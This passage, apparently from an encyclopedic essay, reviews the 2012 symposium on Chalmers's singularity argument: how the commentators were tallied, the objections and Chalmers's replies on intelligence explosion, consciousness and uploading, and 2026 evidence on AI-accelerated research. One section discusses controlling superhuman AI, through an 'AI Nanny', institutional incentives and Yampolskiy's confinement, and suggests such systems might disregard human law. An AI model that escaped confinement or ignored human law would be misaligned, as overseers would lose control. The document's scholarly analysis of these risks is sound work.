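| Wholly sceptical | 7 | 0 |
| Not placed | 0 | 1 |
| Articles | 12 | 14 |

Of the 26 articles, 15 are favourable. Twelve articles concentrate on whether a singularity will happen, and only four of these are favourable, while eight are sceptical to some degree. The other 11 favourable articles concentrate on different subjects.

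This is partly to be expected. People who think a singularity is impossible have little reason to write about how to manage one, while sympathetic readers can take the possibility for granted and discuss the consequences. The pattern therefore doesn't show that people who examined the argument closely tended to reject it. Chalmers thought that only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics (Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky) had engaged with his arguments in detail. But the pattern does make "15 of 26 in favour" a misleading summary of how well his case for an intelligence explosion fared. Schmidhuber and Tipler were the only contributors who endorsed a singularity and also made its likelihood their main subject, and each relied on his own arguments rather than Chalmers's.

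### Counting contributors and counting opinion

The sorting is also by Chalmers, whose own article was under discussion. There is no sign that he tilted it in his favour, and he found seven outright opponents and only four outright supporters. But he sorted the papers by how they bore on his article, and another reader could have classified several of them differently. Awret summarises Prinz as holding that either we are already uploads and the singularity is here, or it "will not materialize". On that reading, Prinz denies any future singularity, which is hard to reconcile with Chalmers's description of him as a mild sceptic.

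Even if every contributor were sorted correctly, the table would not show what AI researchers or philosophers in general believed in 2012. Awret had invited some contributors and others had answered the journal's call, so people with a strong view, or with an existing paper or theory that fitted the subject, were more likely to appear.

A survey is a better way to find that out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports how people who had published work on AI rated the chance that a version of the argument was broadly correct. In this version, AI systems do nearly all research and development, and within less than five years the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster. The median answer was 41–60% in each of three rounds since 2016, which had 232, 386 and 299 respondents.

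That figure isn't directly comparable with the six favourable articles out of eight. The survey question was about the speed of technological progress over a few years, whereas Chalmers's argument was about intelligence and allowed decades for each step. Respondents could also answer "about even", which is hard to place in Chalmers's four groups. Someone who gave the singularity a 50% chance could count as sympathetic for taking it seriously, or as mildly sceptical for not calling it likely.

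## What the commentators argued and how Chalmers answered

### Whether a singularity will come

McDermott attacked the step from AI+ to AI++. In words that Chalmers quotes in his reply, he objected that a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Suppose the first AI+ is one unit more intelligent than its designers, its successor adds half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on. The gains add up to

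1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2,

so no system in the series ever gets two units above the starting point, however many generations there are.

Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition in the argument. Under that definition, each generation gains at least a fixed amount, δ, so the gains add up without limit. If δ is a tenth of a unit, every 20 generations add at least two units.

With this stipulation the argument has no formal mistake, but the disagreement moves to the premise that each system will produce another that is at least δ better. Chalmers accepts that a critic could question that premise. In the halving series, for example, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, so if δ is 0.1, the fifth gain is too small and the chain ends after four generations.

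McDermott did question it, arguing that no method of improving AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that extendible methods matter only for the earlier step, from AI to AI+, where a small improvement is enough. After that he expects smarter systems to keep finding new methods, because small differences in design ability tend to produce much larger differences in the things designed. He may be right about human designers, but they all lie within a narrow band of intelligence, and the pattern might not continue far above it.

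Chalmers also had a fallback argument that doesn't require better algorithms. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the being would have to think 158 million times faster than a person just to replace one of those geniuses. Chalmers says it would be at least as far above humans as humans are above dogs. McDermott's point about convergence doesn't affect this argument, which depends on hardware and on counting speed as a kind of intelligence. Hutter, who thought the boundary between speed and intelligence hard to draw, has since made a similar case with Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and other colleagues. Their paper *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that growing computing power would produce superintelligence even if each model stayed at the human level. The Chinese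 technology outlet 新智元, in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), summarises their projection that a thousand copies, multiplying tenfold every year, would become 100 million in five years.

Bringsjord based his objection on the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an abstract model of step-by-step calculation, and ordinary computers can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't. Bringsjord put systems with this much computing power in a class called M2, and hypothetical systems with more in a class called M3. He argued that an M2 system can never create an M3 system, so a series that starts from ordinary AI can never reach AI++. He also argued that humans are in M3, in which case AI, confined to M2, can't even match them.

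Chalmers's best answer is that a system's computational class doesn't determine how intelligent it is. If humans are in M2, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein is near the top of the class. Chalmers defines AI++ by its distance from the most intelligent human, so there may be plenty of room for it in M2, which is enough to defeat the first argument. He adds that if nature contains processes no Turing machine can compute, an AI that can manipulate physical materials might use those processes to build an M3 system.

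Against the second argument, Chalmers says there is little reason to place humans in M3, and that if they are there, engineers could exploit whatever natural processes put them there. But if humans are in M3, his main argument for human-level AI, that a computer could emulate a brain, presumably fails for ordinary computers. Human-level AI might still be possible, but only on a kind of machine that nobody knows how to build. Chalmers notes that Bringsjord's commentary contains no argument that humans are in M3.

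Shulman and Bostrom had more effect on Chalmers's position than either of these critics. One of his two arguments for human-level AI was that blind evolution had produced intelligence, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom objected that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion trillion, it will still appear somewhere in a large enough universe, and anyone who considers the question will live on such a planet. People would find intelligence in their own past whether it evolves easily or almost never, so finding it there may tell them little about how easily it evolves.

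One way out is the self-indication assumption, under which people should favour hypotheses that imply more observers. If "easy" and "hard" start out equally likely, and "easy" implies a thousand times as many intelligent beings, the assumption makes "easy" a thousand times as probable as "hard". Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption, but it is contentious because people would have to favour any theory that fills the universe with observers before anyone had looked for them. He also agrees with Shulman and Bostrom that the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is evidence, because humans would have been here to ask the question even if octopuses had not become intelligent. But octopuses are far less intelligent than humans, and the remaining steps to human intelligence could still be the hard part.

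Plotnitsky had raised a different worry about the same argument, that evolution may depend on more complexity than people can reproduce. Chalmers concluded that the evolutionary argument should have "a secondary role" and the argument from brain emulation the primary one. His "seat-of-the-pants" estimates for emulation were one century to simulate individual cells and their connections, another to capture any remaining structure that matters, and a third for the body and its surroundings. One sound argument would be enough to support the premise, but after this concession Chalmers relied mainly on a technology that, by his own estimates, could take centuries to arrive.

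Hanson thought that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because intelligence is growing anyway. Average IQ scores rise by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture and the economy grow as well. He argued that these trends, left alone, would eventually lead to AI++. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time limit. Three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which would give the average person a score of 190 by today's standards. That is about the level of AI+, but far short of AI++, which requires a gap like that between a human and a mouse.

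The arithmetic settles the matter for IQ, but economic growth is harder to dismiss. Hanson had observed that human communities made an advance over the past 100,000 years comparable to that from mouse to human, and he expected another within centuries. Making the same advance in 300 years would require progress about 330 times faster, and Chalmers objected that Hanson gave no argument for such a speed-up. Hanson does describe a precedent in *Hutter on Singularity*, where he says that farming societies changed faster than foraging ones, and industrial societies faster still. But a third jump would need a cause, and if that cause is AI, the obvious candidate, Hanson's alternative to a singularity starts to resemble a singularity itself.

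Several other commentators objected that Chalmers had left out something essential to intelligence. Greenfield offered "reality checks" from neuroscience and stressed understanding, which she thought information processing might not capture. Chalmers answered that his argument still works if "understanding" replaces "intelligence" throughout. Heylighen argued that intelligence requires a body in a rich environment, and Chalmers replied that designers could give an AI a robot body or simulate its surroundings along with its brain.

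Aleksander thought that building something smarter than a human would take complete self-knowledge and a finished cognitive psychology. Chalmers replied that machine learning might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one. He seems to have been right so far, since the models that now help with AI research came from machine learning, and psychology is still unfinished. Prinz expected a catastrophe to come first, partly because we may be living in a simulation whose makers would destroy us before we could threaten them. Chalmers suggested that such makers would probably run millions of simulations unobserved, "overnight, as it were", and collect the statistics afterwards.

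Schmidhuber and Tipler, two of the wholehearted supporters, made arguments of their own. Schmidhuber argued that his Gödel machines, programs designed to rewrite their own code when they can prove that a change is worthwhile, were already well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers noted that their implementation lagged far behind the theory. Tipler argued that the universe must end in a collapse that only artificial intelligence could steer. Chalmers said he didn't know enough physics to judge this, but that even if it were true, an AI no more intelligent than a human might be able to steer the collapse.

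### How to handle one

Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ system that would watch for and prevent further attempts to build AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers objected that a nanny must be harder to build than an unconstrained system of the same intelligence. By the time someone finished a nanny at level *n*, he argued, someone else would have an ordinary system at level *n* + 1, and the nanny would be obsolete.

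This is a good objection if the competitors start at the same point. If the nanny's builders are three years ahead and the extra work takes two, they still finish first. Chalmers allows for something like this when he mentions a worldwide project with resources far beyond any rival's. He doubts that countries could coordinate one, and warns that a single breakaway project could leave everyone worse off than if nobody had tried. His objection is therefore about the lead the builders would need, and Goertzel's plan depends on how likely they are to get it.

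Hanson would rely on existing institutions. He compared the conflict between humans and machines to the one between generations, in which the old use contracts and payments to keep the young loyal. Chalmers answered that humans may have too little to offer AI+ systems, and that such systems may have no reason to respect human law, just as invaders had little reason to keep the laws of indigenous societies. Hanson's scheme therefore depends on machines having suitable values, which is the problem Chalmers started with. Yampolskiy analysed how to keep an AI confined and thought it should never be released. Chalmers thought someone would eventually build an unconfined AI+ anyway, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

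### Consciousness and surviving an upload

Dennett read the target article as a puzzle about Chalmers's views on consciousness. *Chalmers’ Singularity*, a blog post from the time, quotes Dennett calling the article "a mystery story of sorts" and "a cunningly devised intellectual trap", and comparing it with Agatha Christie. The mystery was how Chalmers could believe that a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious and still hold the further-fact view, on which complete physical knowledge leaves questions about consciousness open. Dennett liked the thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time, but thought it should have led Chalmers to give up that view.

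Chalmers answered that these are separate questions. The thought experiment shows at most that if a system made of neurons or silicon is conscious, its functional duplicate in the other material is too. Type-A materialists such as Dennett, who see no gap between physical processes and consciousness in the brain, will see none in the machine, and those who see a gap in the brain will see an equal one in the machine.

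This reply succeeds in showing that the two beliefs are consistent, but it doesn't show that the gap exists. Chalmers relies on familiar arguments for the gap, such as the one about Mary, a scientist in a black-and-white room who doesn't know what it is like to see red. He and Dennett each think the other assumes what he needs to prove, and the symposium didn't bring them closer to agreement. Dennett also offered seven psychological explanations of Chalmers's view, including faith, fame and Freud. Chalmers called them "hopeless" because Ray Kurzweil and the psychologist Steven Pinker seem to share his belief in a gap and none of the explanations fits them. He also complained that Dennett had misquoted him as saying that no argument could change his mind.

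Corabi and Schneider doubted that anyone could survive being uploaded. If a scan destroyed a brain in Australia and a computer in the United States started running the copy, the person would have moved without passing through the points between, and they argued that objects don't move like that. Chalmers answered with the example of Yale University, which moved to New Haven in the early eighteenth century. If the move had happened by decree, the university would have changed places without crossing the land between, and databases can move in much the same way.

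The example refutes a general rule about objects, but people may differ from the objects that break the rule. Yale's location depends partly on people agreeing about it, whereas nobody can move a tree by decree. Chalmers considers one possible difference, that people might be fundamental entities and universities not, and points out that Corabi and Schneider can't appeal to it because they mean their argument to hold for materialists too. But trees aren't fundamental either, and they don't jump, so we still have to ask whether a person is more like a database or a tree, which is close to the original question.

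Chalmers does better on gradual uploading. Corabi and Schneider had described a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the copy comes into being. Gradual uploading as Chalmers conceives it has no such moment, because each replacement part works together with what remains of the brain. Corabi and Schneider also argued that if gradual uploading preserves a stream of consciousness, it could preserve it in two places at once. Chalmers replied that a spare copy with no effect on the brain isn't part of the process, and that two copies which both take part are most naturally seen as one system. If the procedure produced two independent people, it would be a case of fission, like splitting a brain while its owner is awake, which puzzled philosophers before anyone proposed uploading.

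Uploading would make the puzzle of fission much more common. Nobody routinely splits brains, but Hutter expected copying a virtual person to be "as cheap and effortless as it is for software and data today". Chalmers suggested that fission might involve a kind of survival that falls short of identity but still gives people most of what they care about.

Chalmers's own view had changed a little since 2010. In the reply he leans towards the deflationary view that there are no deep facts about survival. He also leans towards an extreme form of it, which Blackmore had defended, on which nobody has a special reason to care about their own future self, though he admits that he finds this sort of concern "impossible to abandon".

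### The proportionality thesis since 2012

Chalmers thought the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligent designers can produce proportionately more intelligent systems. He found it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on it. McDermott came closest, but his doubts were about convergence and extendible methods in general.

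The most useful test of the thesis in Chalmers's reply came from a teacher in the audience at Berkeley, who suggested that Good's reasoning might also apply to teaching. In the parallel argument Chalmers wrote out, a "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity, including teaching teachers, so it could produce better teachers still, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and brains have limited capacity. Since the two arguments have the same form, a defender of Good's needs to show that designing AI differs from teaching in a way that makes his argument convincing. Chalmers leaves that as an exercise.

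The philosopher David Thorstad later took up the neglected question in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), arguing that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on implausible assumptions about growth. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas, and one slow part of a process can hold up all the rest. Huge increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance. These points are evidence for McDermott's worry about diminishing returns, but they don't prove that returns must diminish fast enough to prevent superintelligence. Thorstad's case is strongest against a rapid and sustained intelligence explosion.

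Evidence from inside an AI company is now available too. Staff of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the AI developer Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. Progress on the main public measurement, an index of benchmark scores, sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). That factor drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI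 accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

METR's findings on bottlenecks are more directly relevant to McDermott's argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR as having observed no strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, limits the finding to no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Outsiders can't properly check either version because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, along with most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

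In October, Google DeepMind, a rival developer, had come to a different conclusion about its own work. A heading in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reads "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the next one adds that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. The two findings are compatible. If AI did a tenth of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only 11% faster. Even if AI did half the work instantly, the pace would only double. However, Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that by the end of November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the latest models, though he didn't claim that the process ran without people.

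Neither company's result settles the proportionality thesis. METR measured how fast models improve, while the thesis is about how much a better designer adds to what it designs. A company could work through McDermott's series of shrinking gains at double speed and still never pass its limit of 2. Google's result isn't a refutation either, because Chalmers's amplification premise concerns systems more intelligent than any human, and people were still doing much of the work. A direct test would give a weaker and a stronger model the same computing power and human help, have each design a successor, and compare the results. Figures for a whole company can't replace that test, because the staff, hardware and methods change along with the models.
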